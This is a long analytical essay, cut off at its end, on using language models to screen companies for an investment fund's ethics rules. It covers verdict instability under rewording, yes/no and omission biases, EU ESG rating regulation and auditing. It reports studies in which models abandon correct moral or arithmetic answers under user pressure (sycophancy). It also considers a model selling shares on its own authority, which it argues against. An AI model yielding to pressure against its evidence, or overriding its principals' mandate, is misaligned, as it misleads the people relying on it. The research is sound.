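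No mandate covers every case, and there are good reasons to let a model use its own moral judgment in the cases left out. For example, a company might sell software for tracking down domestic workers who have run away from abusive employers. Nothing in the definition above clearly covers this, so a model that followed the text literally might clear the company, but one with decent values would identify the problem. Anthropic generally favours good judgment over strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Norway's guidelines also left room for judgment, with a final criterion for "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms".

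The main objection is that the fund's beneficiaries never authorised the model's values. The Council also uses its own judgment, but the finance ministry appoints its five members for four years at a time, under published guidelines. A model's values come largely from a private developer, which can change them in the next version. The objection applies even if the values are good, just as a trustee who gives a pensioner's savings to an excellent charity has still misused the money.

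This objection is strong, but it does not rule out delegation permanently. Beneficiaries do not approve every analyst's moral views either, and Norway's fund also belongs to future generations, who cannot vote. Parliament could authorise a model to judge certain questions, just as it accepted a council with wide discretion. It would have to specify the model version and the questions, and keep the power to withdraw permission.

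Parliament would still need to settle the largest disagreements by a vote. Even Stoltenberg's Labour Party is divided over nuclear weapons. Fawzi Warsame, who leads its youth organisation, objects to earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity", as Norway's News in English reports. If the mandate left the question of nuclear weapons open, a model would decide it according to its training.

Without such permission, a model can still use its moral judgment to raise questions. It could mark the tracking software as "uncertain", describe the possible harm, and note that no rule covers it. The people responsible for the mandate could then decide about the company and write a rule for similar cases. A mistaken flag would waste an hour or two of their time, but a model that sold the shares on its own authority would be imposing its values on other people's savings. The model's values would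 still influence which questions it raised.

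## Whether a model's moral verdict survives rewording

An investor may give a model the same file under two rules to see whether the verdict changes. If the file and the rule stay the same, changing only irrelevant features of the question should not change the verdict. The table shows seven ways to test this on Lorrin Gloves, the invented company that locks away its migrant workers' passports.

| What changes | Example |
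|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeated run) | The fund asks the same question again |
| Paraphrase | "Holds its workers' passports" becomes "keeps its workers' passports" |
| Order of options | "Exclude or keep?" becomes "Keep or exclude?" |
| Framing | "Should the fund exclude Lorrin?" becomes "Should the fund keep Lorrin?" |
| Language | The fund asks in Norwegian instead of English |
| User pressure | An analyst replies, "I think Lorrin is fine" |
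| Model version | The fund moves to a newer model |

A changed verdict is a fault only if the rewording added no information. If the analyst adds, for example, that inspectors have seen the workers holding their own passports, the model should reconsider.

### Flip rate and Cohen's kappa

If a fund asks a model about 100 companies using two wordings of the same question, the flip rate is the share of companies for which the verdict changes.

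| | Second wording: exclude | Second wording: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording: exclude | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First wording: keep | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The verdict changes for 4 + 6 = 10 companies, a flip rate of 10%. This sounds good, but the model keeps most companies under either wording, so many of its verdicts would match even if the two sets had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

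κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the model excludes companies under each wording. In the example, pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.49 here reflects a real weakness, because the model excludes 16 companies under at least one wording but only 6 under both. If it had excluded half the companies under each wording, the same 10% flip rate would have given a kappa of 0.80.

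A flip rate also needs a baseline, because some verdicts change even when the question stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. The researchers then changed the text or the prompt but kept the conflict the same.

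| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement in three runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt again did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of them. This matters to a fund because the same facts may reach it in a worker's letter or in a newspaper report. Changing the layout of the prompt had about as large an effect, so a fund that asked for the explanation before the verdict, perhaps to make the output easier to read, could end up with a different exclusion list.

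The last row overstates how often the verdict changed, because about a fifth of the replies without instructions gave no verdict. There were also more possible answers than "exclude" and "keep", and so more ways to disagree.

Verdicts changed mostly in ambiguous cases. Changes to the text altered a model's verdict 54% of the time when it had first blamed no one, compared with 8.9% when it had first blamed the other person.

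### Doing nothing and saying "no"

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 clear moral scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models followed common sense in the clear scenarios and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. But some were unsure even about the commonsense answer because their replies depended on how the question was worded. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

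In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) identified two biases that push verdicts in a particular direction. They first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, which was stronger in the models than in people in the moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example from questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

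The other bias is a tendency to answer "no". Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call?" ask about the same choice, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Cheung and colleagues compared such pairs in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, and most of the models leaned towards "no". 404 Media reports that for everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement, contrary to the hypothesis that they would agree too readily.

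To find the cause of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. One had only been pretrained, which means it had learned from a large body of text. Another had been trained further as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had been trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases. They therefore probably came from the training that makes a model a well-behaved chatbot, rather than from the pretraining text or from further training in general.

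This explanation is convincing for Llama 3.1, but the comparison covers only one family of models. The explanation would also show why developers missed the problem, because people who rate chatbot answers one at a time can't see that the model gave the opposite verdict when the question was reversed.

### Whether newer models are more stable

Simple paraphrasing now seems to have little effect on models' moral verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Every model gave the same verdict for at least nine of the ten pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Asking the same question three times changed the verdict in at most 7 of 100 scenarios. Changing only irrelevant characteristics, such as nationality, religion or age, still changed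 DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict in three of ten scenarios, or in one of ten with reasoning switched on.

The evidence on yes-or-no questions is more mixed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models, for a total of 1.35 million queries. Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, varied which answer came first, and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with letters or other labels. These changes separate a preference for a particular word from a preference for the answer in a particular position.

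Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias towards "no" of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. It answered "no" nearly every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The word "no" itself accounted for 0.70 of the bias, and its position after "yes" accounted for the other 0.21. When the model reasoned at length, the bias shrank by 0.70.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the same test, with a bias of 0.08 towards "no". But when letters replaced "yes" and "no" as the answers, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A model that seems unbiased in one answer format can be biased in another.

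All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. Huang measured so many possible biases that a few would appear by chance, but biases of 0.91 and 0.42 are too large to explain that way. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a smaller bias. On 240 short moral stories, recent models had a yes-or-no bias of at most 6.6 percentage points when nobody pressured them. The two results are compatible because the models strongly favored one answer for most of these stories, while Huang's larger figure came from difficult dilemmas. Huang also found that the bias nearly vanishes where a model strongly favors one answer and is largest where it is almost evenly split.

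Omission bias is harder to track. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it by reversing what happens if nobody acts. In one version of a scenario, a friend waits for your instruction before putting down a badly injured deer. In the other, the friend will do it unless you intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should die would give the instruction in the first version and not intervene in the second. A model that does nothing in both shows omission bias, because it lets the deer live in one and die in the other.

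Across 218 such pairs, the share in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the share was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average share was 30% for these scenarios and 17% for a random selection. None of the eight models in the main test was among the strongest of 2026, so this study can't show whether the best current models still have the bias.

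The problem has therefore shrunk for clear cases, and for some models on difficult ones, but a buyer cannot assume that a newer model is more stable. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that updates changed the models' judgments but did not necessarily bring them closer to people's. Huang also documents a model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, so a fund's screening could become less stable without the fund knowingly changing anything.

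### "Exclude this company?" and "Keep this company?"

A fund could ask a model "Should the fund exclude this company?" or "Should the fund keep this company?" No published study appears to have tested these two questions on real holdings, so the discussion below is inferred from the experiments on moral dilemmas.

Suppose the evidence on Lorrin is so balanced that an unbiased model would exclude it in half its runs. Now suppose the model has a bias that adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a "no".

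| Question | Chance of "no" | Chance that the fund excludes Lorrin |
|---|---|---|
| Should the fund exclude Lorrin? | 65% | 35% |
| Should the fund keep Lorrin? | 65% | 65% |

If the fund had 200 equally balanced cases, it would exclude about 70 companies with one question and 130 with the other. The 60 extra exclusions would depend on a choice of verb that the prompt's writer may not have thought about. A model biased towards affirming the question, like GPT-5.6 Luna with lettered answers, would produce the opposite pattern.

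Omission bias, a preference for inaction, complicates this. If the fund already owns Lorrin shares, doing nothing means keeping them, so the bias favours Lorrin under both wordings. It reinforces a bias towards answering "no" when the question is "exclude?" and opposes it when the question is "keep?". If the fund doesn't own the shares, doing nothing means not buying them. A model with omission bias could therefore advise the fund to keep the shares if it owned them and not to buy them if it didn't, on the same evidence.

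To test for omission bias, the fund could borrow the design of Lee and colleagues and ask "Should the fund sell Lorrin?" and then "The fund will sell Lorrin tomorrow unless you stop the sale. Should you stop it?" If the model answers "no" to both, its answers favour whatever is already going to happen. Comparing "exclude?" with "keep?" would not reveal this bias, because keeping the shares is the inactive choice in both questions.

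### When an analyst disagrees

If a portfolio manager who likes Lorrin objects to a model's flag, the model might withdraw it just because the manager disagrees, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. To measure it, Huang and Zhang showed eleven recent models their own earlier verdicts on whether an action was wrong or acceptable, added one line from a user, and asked again. They also ran every test without the user's line to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

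Models differed in whether they changed their verdicts more often after a user's opinion or after a challenge. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict in an extra 38% of cases, compared with 5% when the user only questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often after a challenge (an extra 22%) than after an opinion (13%). Neither had much effect on Opus 5. A fund that tested only one kind of pressure could choose the wrong model for its staff.

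Pressure had the greatest effect on close cases. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5 was most divided, an opposing opinion changed an extra 92% of its verdicts. Even where Sonnet 5 had given the same answer 21 times in a row, the opinion changed an extra 17.5%. A model can therefore be consistent across repeated runs and still change its verdict when a confident colleague disagrees.

A model that never changes its answer would also be flawed, because the analyst is sometimes right. Huang and Zhang repeated the test on arithmetic problems, where they could check whether each change was correct. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and usually ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

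Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, argue that models can't tell right hints from wrong ones on moral questions. They told nine models, most of them older, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the hint was right and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

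The result is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing because each question had two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, hints towards the benchmark's answers should work as well as hints away from them. The hints also contained no arguments, so the study shows that these models often yield to claims of authority and popularity, but not that they would respond the same way to good and bad moral arguments.

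A fund can limit how much analysts' opinions sway the model's verdict by recording the verdict before anyone discusses it. An analyst who disagrees could then add a document to the file and, without stating an opinion, run the question again in a new conversation. If the verdict changes, the new document is a more likely cause than the analyst's seniority.

### The language of the question

Norges Bank Investment Management uses models to read local media in many languages, so its screening depends on the models judging similar conduct the same way in each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models made systematically different moral judgments in different languages, and that translation alone did not explain the differences. The models' verdicts generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the human judgments came from Chinese sources.

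The finding doesn't show whether the difference comes from the language of the question or the language the model reasons in, which can differ. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most studies don't separate the two. The distinction is useful to a fund because it can tell the model to reason in English but can't choose the language of a newspaper in Lorrin's town.

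A fund could test whether translation changes a model's verdict by giving it the original article and a careful human translation, with the same instructions. If the verdicts differed, the fund could ask the model to list the facts in each version. If workers "stored" their passports in the office in one list but managers took them in the other, the model would have misread one of the texts. If the lists matched and the verdicts still differed, the language would be affecting the moral judgment itself.

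### People's inconsistency, averaging and firm criteria

Defenders of delegation can reply that people are inconsistent too. People have an omission bias, and their answers shift a little with the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 of the models' free-form replies by whom they blamed. The two agreed on 66%, with a kappa of 0.57, while the models' verdicts under different prompt layouts agreed on 68%, with a kappa of 0.55. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to expect perfect agreement from a machine.

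This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a model for any inconsistency, but it is less persuasive about a bias in one direction. An analyst may be too lenient one day and too strict another, so some of these errors will cancel out over many companies. A bias towards "no" moves every borderline company the same way, and a fund that uses one prompt for 7,000 companies applies that bias to all of them.

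Averaging over wordings reduces such a bias. In the Lorrin example, the chance of exclusion was 35% with one question and 65% with the other, which average to the 50% that an unbiased model would give. The bias cancels completely only if it shifts both figures by the same amount. If an unbiased model would exclude a company 95% of the time, the same bias lowers the figure to 80% for "exclude?" but can raise it only to 100% for "keep?", so the average is 90%. This error seldom matters when the verdict is so clear. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for leaving the portfolio as it is.

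A fund could avoid yes-or-no questions. Huang described each dilemma and two courses of action, let the models write their decisions in their own words, and had other models classify the replies. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of the replies, and two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both classified. The decisions also matched the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales fairly closely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got much less stable results from free text, probably because they gave the models only the story and didn't ask for a decision.

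When the wordings produce different verdicts, the disagreement is more useful than the average. An average of 50% means that Lorrin is a close case that somebody should read, and a program that rounds it to "exclude" or "keep" discards this information. Repeating the same question is an easier way to spot fragile verdicts, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts that varied between runs were also more likely to change with the text. But for 38% of their dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after trivial edits and changed when the dilemma was written from another point of view, so a fund that only repeats its question will miss many fragile cases.

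Firm criteria should help most, because models are least stable where the answer is unclear. In Madur's study, the five models all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, but their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. Wording has little room to influence a verdict under a product-based criterion, and it has less room under a detailed instruction on forced labour than under the phrase "serious violations". Lee and colleagues found that having a model consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes made the model favour action too much.

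These experiments did not use investors' mandates, so the benefit for screening is another inference. Even detailed criteria leave some judgments to the model, such as whether two newspapers with the same owner count as independent sources, and those judgments could also depend on the wording.

### Stable but wrong

Stability is useful only if the model can also distinguish between companies. A model that answered "keep" for every company would have a flip rate of zero, and Cohen's kappa would not detect this problem because pₒ and pₑ would both be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero.

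Training a model to be more consistent does not necessarily improve its judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But in a separate test that presented the same conflict from each side, the rate at which the model sided with whoever told the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. A fund that tested only option order would have seen verdict changes fall by more than half, but would have missed that the model still tended to believe Lorrin's manager when it read the manager's account and the workers when it read theirs.

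Four worked examples in the prompt did better than the training. When the researchers chose examples that targeted these faults, the share of verdicts that changed with option order fell to 2.1%, and the share that sided with the narrator fell to 26.8%. Arbitrary examples also reduced changes due to option order, to 4.3%, but the model then sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time. Sensitivity to option order was evidently easy to fix, while the tendency to side with the narrator improved only when the examples addressed it.

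A verdict can also be stable because the model relies on the same incomplete evidence for every wording. Suppose the search missed the newspaper article about Lorrin, and the file contains only the company's sustainability report. The model could answer "no breach found" across twenty wordings and three languages, and give the same answer when an analyst objects. Its flip rate would be zero, but it would have missed that the workers don't have their passports.

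## What European law requires when a model rates companies

A saver who suspects that a model's rating is stable but wrong needs a way to find out how the model reached it. In the European Union, the main law on this is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026. Investors and others had complained that ESG raters, who often disagree about the same company, did not explain their methods. The regulation therefore makes raters disclose a good deal, including their use of artificial intelligence. But it covers only ratings that somebody publishes or sells, so almost none of it applies to a fund that runs a model for its own portfolio.

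### When a verdict is a rating

A score or opinion needs a ranking system to be an ESG rating, but that system can be very simple. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises ESG raters, explains in *Defined ranking system* (2026) that a rating expresses the provider's "value judgement" and needs only two ordered categories. A model that sorts companies into "breach" and "no breach found" under fixed instructions therefore probably produces ESG ratings, even if its owner calls them flags.

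The regulation does not cover raw data, and its preamble counts datasets on ESG controversies as data. Suppose Birch, the invented rater that gave Lorrin Gloves a good score, uses a model to find the newspaper article about the workers' locked-up passports. If Birch sells clients a translation of the article, it is selling data, but if it also marks Lorrin red for a severe violation, it is probably selling a rating. This distinction is awkward for screening, because a model that misses the article does the same damage in both cases. The European Commission must review by January 2029 whether the regulation should also cover data providers.

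### Who needs authorisation

A firm needs ESMA's authorisation if it issues ESG ratings and publishes or distributes them "on a professional basis". ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) explains this phrase as meaning a professional or commercial service. Raters from outside the EU have other options, such as having an authorised company in the same group endorse their ratings.

Existing raters had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026 and apply by 2 November, and they may continue to operate while they wait for a decision. Clarity AI announces its application in its *Regulatory Disclosures*. ESMA has 25 working days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or up to 120 if the rater outsources work, so some decisions may not come until about June 2027.

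ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) contained 13 firms on 13 August, all of them small raters under a lighter regime that lasts up to three years. To qualify, a firm must stay within at least two of three limits: 50 employees, €10 million in turnover and €5 million in assets. Small raters must make the same disclosures as large ones, but most of the rules on records and conflicts of interest do not apply to them. The limits do not depend on how many companies a firm rates. With language models, a firm with five employees can now read the news about 7,000 companies, which it could not have done before, and it would still count as small.

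### The disclosure about AI

The regulation's annex on disclosure requires a rater to publish, where applicable, a "reference to the use of artificial intelligence in the data collection or rating process". The reference must cover the "current limitations and risks" of using AI. The rater must also give its clients and the companies it rates an explanation of any AI methodology it used.

These duties require little disclosure. Birch could probably meet the public one with a short statement that it uses language models to read the news and that they sometimes make mistakes. The annex does not require Birch to name the model, publish the prompt or report how many offenders the model misses, and the regulation lets raters keep trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026) adds detail to 13 of the annex's 17 public disclosures, but not to the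 one on AI. It does require raters to tell clients and rated companies about potential shortcomings of any "pre-established statistical or algorithmic systems" they use. If ESMA applies this to language models, an honest disclosure would have to mention a known bias towards answering "no".

Supervisors have published little else on AI in ESG ratings. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* lists 16 questions and answers about the regulation, and none of the titles mentions AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, which concerns finance in general rather than ESG ratings, reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms and that lawyers expect it to crack down.

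Some of the regulation's other duties may reveal more about a model than the AI clause does. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance factors into one rating must publish the weight of each. If Birch asks a model to rate Lorrin from 1 to 10, it cannot state the weights, because the weighting happens inside the model and may differ for the next company. Birch would probably have to get a separate score for each factor and combine them with a fixed formula. It must also explain when a rating has changed because of a material change in its models, which should include a move to a new version of the language model. However, the rater sets its own criteria for which changes to its methodology are material.

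### Records, conflicts of interest and penalties

A rater must keep records for five years in a form that makes it possible to "replicate and fully understand" each rating. With a language model, Birch could store the prompt, the documents, the model version and the answer so that an inspector could follow what happened. But running the model again might produce a different answer, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by then. ESMA has not said how strictly it will interpret "replicate". If it requires the same result, raters would be safer with an open model they can store themselves.

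The rules on conflicts of interest were written with human analysts in mind. A rater may not sell consulting, issue credit ratings or audit accounts. It may offer banking or investment services only if it keeps them separate from its ratings, and it needs ESMA's permission to provide benchmarks. Its analysts may not trade the shares of companies they rate, and must wait nine months before taking a senior job at one.

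The rules also cover conflicts of interest that come from a rater's suppliers. If Birch uses Claude to rate Anthropic or one of its competitors, the developer has an interest in the result. Paying for a hosted model probably counts as outsourcing when the model does the assessment. Birch would then remain fully responsible for the rating and would have to make sure the developer tells it about changes that could materially affect the work. ESMA can demand information from the supplier. If Birch fails to manage a conflict, ESMA can make it end the relationship or stop providing ratings.

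ESMA can also inspect a rater's offices, suspend its authorisation and fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover. But public authorities may not interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. ESMA can therefore punish Birch for hiding that its model ignores forced labour, but it can't order Birch to take forced labour into account. The regulation also requires methods to be "rigorous" and "capable of justification". A rater whose verdicts change with the wording of its question may fail that test, but it could reply that ESMA is interfering with its method.

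### Three users of the same model

Suppose a vendor, an asset manager and an occupational pension fund, all based in the EU, use the same model to assess Lorrin. The vendor is too large to qualify for the lighter regime. The table shows which of the regulation's duties apply to each.

| Duty | Vendor that sells ratings | Asset manager that publishes a score for its funds | Pension fund that screens for itself |
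|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by ESMA | Yes | No | No |
| Public statement about AI | Yes | Yes, if it uses the score in marketing | No |
| Explanation of the AI method to clients and rated companies | Yes | No | No |
| Notice to a company before its first rating | Yes, two working days | No | No |
| Records that allow replication | Yes, for five years | No | No |
| The regulation's rules on conflicts of interest | Yes | No | No |

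The asset manager is exempt from authorisation because other EU laws already regulate it and its funds. If it advertises a fund with its own score, it must publish the same information on its website as a vendor would, including the statement about AI, and link to it from the advertisement. If it sold the scores separately to other investors, it would probably need authorisation. It may also republish a vendor's ratings instead of producing its own, but since 2 November 2026 only if the vendor is on ESMA's register, as ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) explains.

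Lorrin has very different rights against the vendor, the asset manager and the pension fund. The vendor must warn Lorrin before the first rating and, on request, show it the data free of charge. Lorrin could then point out a factual error, for example that the article describes a different factory, but it has no right to influence the method. It can also complain, and people who did not work on the rating must investigate. Lorrin could learn from the asset manager's website that the manager uses AI. The pension fund doesn't have to tell Lorrin anything.

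### In-house screening

The EU regulation on ESG ratings does not cover in-house screening. ESMA's *ESG ratings used for internal purposes or in-house financial services* (2026), an answer from the European Commission, confirms that a regulated financial firm may use its own ratings internally as long as it does not publish them or distribute them to a third party. Its examples include risk management and building portfolios for companies in the same group.

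Some funds have begun to replace their vendor with a chatbot, which takes them out of the regulated market. Even if the same model read the same article and reached the same verdict, Lorrin would lose its right to notice and the fund would lose its right to an explanation of the AI method. The chatbot's developer probably doesn't count as a rater either, because the preamble exempts private ratings that one customer orders and nobody else receives, and a chatbot's answer fits that description fairly well.

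The exemption for internal use also gives funds a reason to keep their verdicts secret. A pension fund that never discloses its verdicts is clearly exempt. If it publishes a list of the companies its model rejected so that members can check them, the list looks much like a rating with two categories, and the fund can no longer claim that its use is purely internal. It probably still needs no authorisation, because it does not provide ratings as a commercial service, but a cautious lawyer might advise it to publish less.

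Norway is outside the EU but adopts many EU financial rules through the European Economic Area, and the regulation is marked as relevant to that area. Even if Norway adopts it, the regulation would almost certainly not cover the oil fund's screen, because Norges Bank does not sell or publish the model's assessments. The bank passes some of them to the Council on Ethics, but that should not bring the screen under the regulation, because the bank doesn't do so commercially.

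### The AI Act, British rules and model risk

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness, pricing a person's life or health insurance, and selecting job applicants, but not judging whether a company is fit to own. A model that leads ten funds to sell Lorrin's shares is therefore not high-risk under the Act, though a model that decides whether Lorrin's manager can have a car loan is.

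The duties for these listed uses, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, but it does not require them to test how the models judge companies.

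The United Kingdom is following the EU in regulating ESG raters. Under the FCA's final rules, published in November 2026 as *PS26/22*, firms that provide ESG ratings in the UK will need authorisation from 29 June 2028 unless an exclusion applies. Applications open on 24 June 2027, as Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*. According to a PwC summary, the FCA's earlier proposals resembled the EU's rules, with requirements on outsourcing, records and conflicts of interest, and also included periodic quality control of the rating process.

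Banks already follow rules on model risk, the risk of harm from wrong or misused models. Since 2024 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that calculate capital with their own models to list all their models, rank them by risk, and have each one validated by people who did not build it. A pension fund could usefully copy this, but the rules don't apply to it. Even a bank might rank a screening model as low-risk, because a wrong verdict on Lorrin would cost it very little money.

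Most pension funds and asset managers in the EU must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and covers the risks of relying on outside technology suppliers. The act would require a fund to have a plan in case its model stops working, but not to check whether the model recognises forced labour.

### Should private judgments stay exempt?

Regulators have good reasons to leave private judgments alone. Disclosure protects clients who can't see how a rater works, but a pension fund that writes its own prompt already knows what it asked for. Investors have always decided for themselves what to own, and nobody has to register before rejecting a company. If every fund needed authorisation, many small ones would go back to buying ratings, and more money would depend on the opinions of a few vendors.

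These reasons fit a small pension fund much better than Norway's oil fund. The European Parliament and Council justify the regulation partly by the "significant impact" that ESG ratings have on markets. The oil fund is so large that its verdicts can affect markets more than those of a minor rater that needs authorisation. If other large investors use the same model in the same way, their private verdicts could together have the effect of a public rating.

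The Norwegian public is also in much the same position as a vendor's clients, because the fund they own invests on their behalf using a screen they can't see. The fund's managers may know the prompt, but that doesn't help the public judge whether the model applies the values parliament chose.

Disclosure would be a better remedy for this than authorisation by ESMA, because ESMA may not interfere with a rater's values and Norwegians did not elect the people who run it. Norway doesn't need EU law to require disclosure. The finance ministry could add a clause to the fund's mandate that makes Norges Bank name the model, describe its known weaknesses, and publish how many flags the model raised and how many of them staff rejected.

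Giving companies notice is harder. If the fund told Lorrin that it was about to sell for financial reasons, the news could leak and lower the price before the sale. An exclusion on ethical grounds can usually wait. If Norway resumes exclusions, it could keep companies' right to comment on a draft and extend it to the model's part in the case. Lorrin would then see which article the model relied on and how it translated the word for "stored".

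## How to audit a model that screens companies

European law does not require a fund to test a model that it uses only for its own portfolio, so the fund, or whoever writes its mandate, has to order the test. The auditor needs the fund's instructions, a set of companies with known verdicts, permission to run the model on altered files, and some staff time, but does not need to see inside the model.

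### Fixing the criterion and the model version

The auditor first records the criterion and its date, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the sources the model may search, and the rule that turns its answer into a flag. These define the screen, so changing any of them produces a different one, which may perform better or worse. It is also best to audit each criterion separately, because a model that is good at finding bribery but poor at finding forced labour could still get a respectable combined score.

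The fund should choose its pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever score the model achieved.

The auditor should test judgement and search separately. In the judgement test, the model gets a complete file on each company. In the search test, it gets only the company's name and has to find the evidence itself, as it would in daily use. If it flags 90% of the offenders when given the file but only 60% when given the name, search failures are causing it to miss about a third of the offenders it could have judged correctly, and rewriting the definition of forced labour will not fix those failures.

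### Test cases from the Council on Ethics

The Norwegian Council on Ethics has published recommendations that can serve as test cases because they set out a rule, the evidence and a verdict. Norges Bank excluded 88 companies, from 22 countries, on the Council's advice between 2015 and 2025. An auditor could give the model the evidence on each company and compare its verdict with the Council's. The original news reports and company replies would be better evidence than the Council's summary of them, because the Council wrote its summary to support a conclusion it had already reached.

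A company whose exclusion was later lifted can serve as two test cases. The Council on Ethics reports that 20 companies had their exclusions lifted during those years. A model should reject such a company when given the old file and accept it when given the new one. If it rejects the company both times, it may be ignoring dates or relying on the company's reputation.

Companies that follow the rules are harder to find. Campaigns and the UN have listed companies with links to the West Bank that the Council on Ethics did not recommend excluding, and these make good difficult test cases. But the lack of a recommendation doesn't prove that a company follows the rules, because the fund may not own it or the Council may have given priority to a worse case. Two people who know the rules should therefore judge each company independently. If they disagree, the auditor can keep the company in the test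 with "uncertain" as the right answer.

The test also needs companies with real but lesser faults. The Council excludes companies only for serious and systematic abuses of workers, so a factory that sometimes pays overtime late should pass. Without such cases, a model that flagged every company with bad press would score very well.

The Council's verdicts may also become less independent of the model if Norges Bank shares its AI tools, as European Pensions reported it plans to do. If the Council relies on those tools to find cases, a company the model misses may never reach the Council, and the test would not reveal the failure. The auditor should add cases found in other ways, such as through trade unions or factory visits.

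### Cases the model may remember

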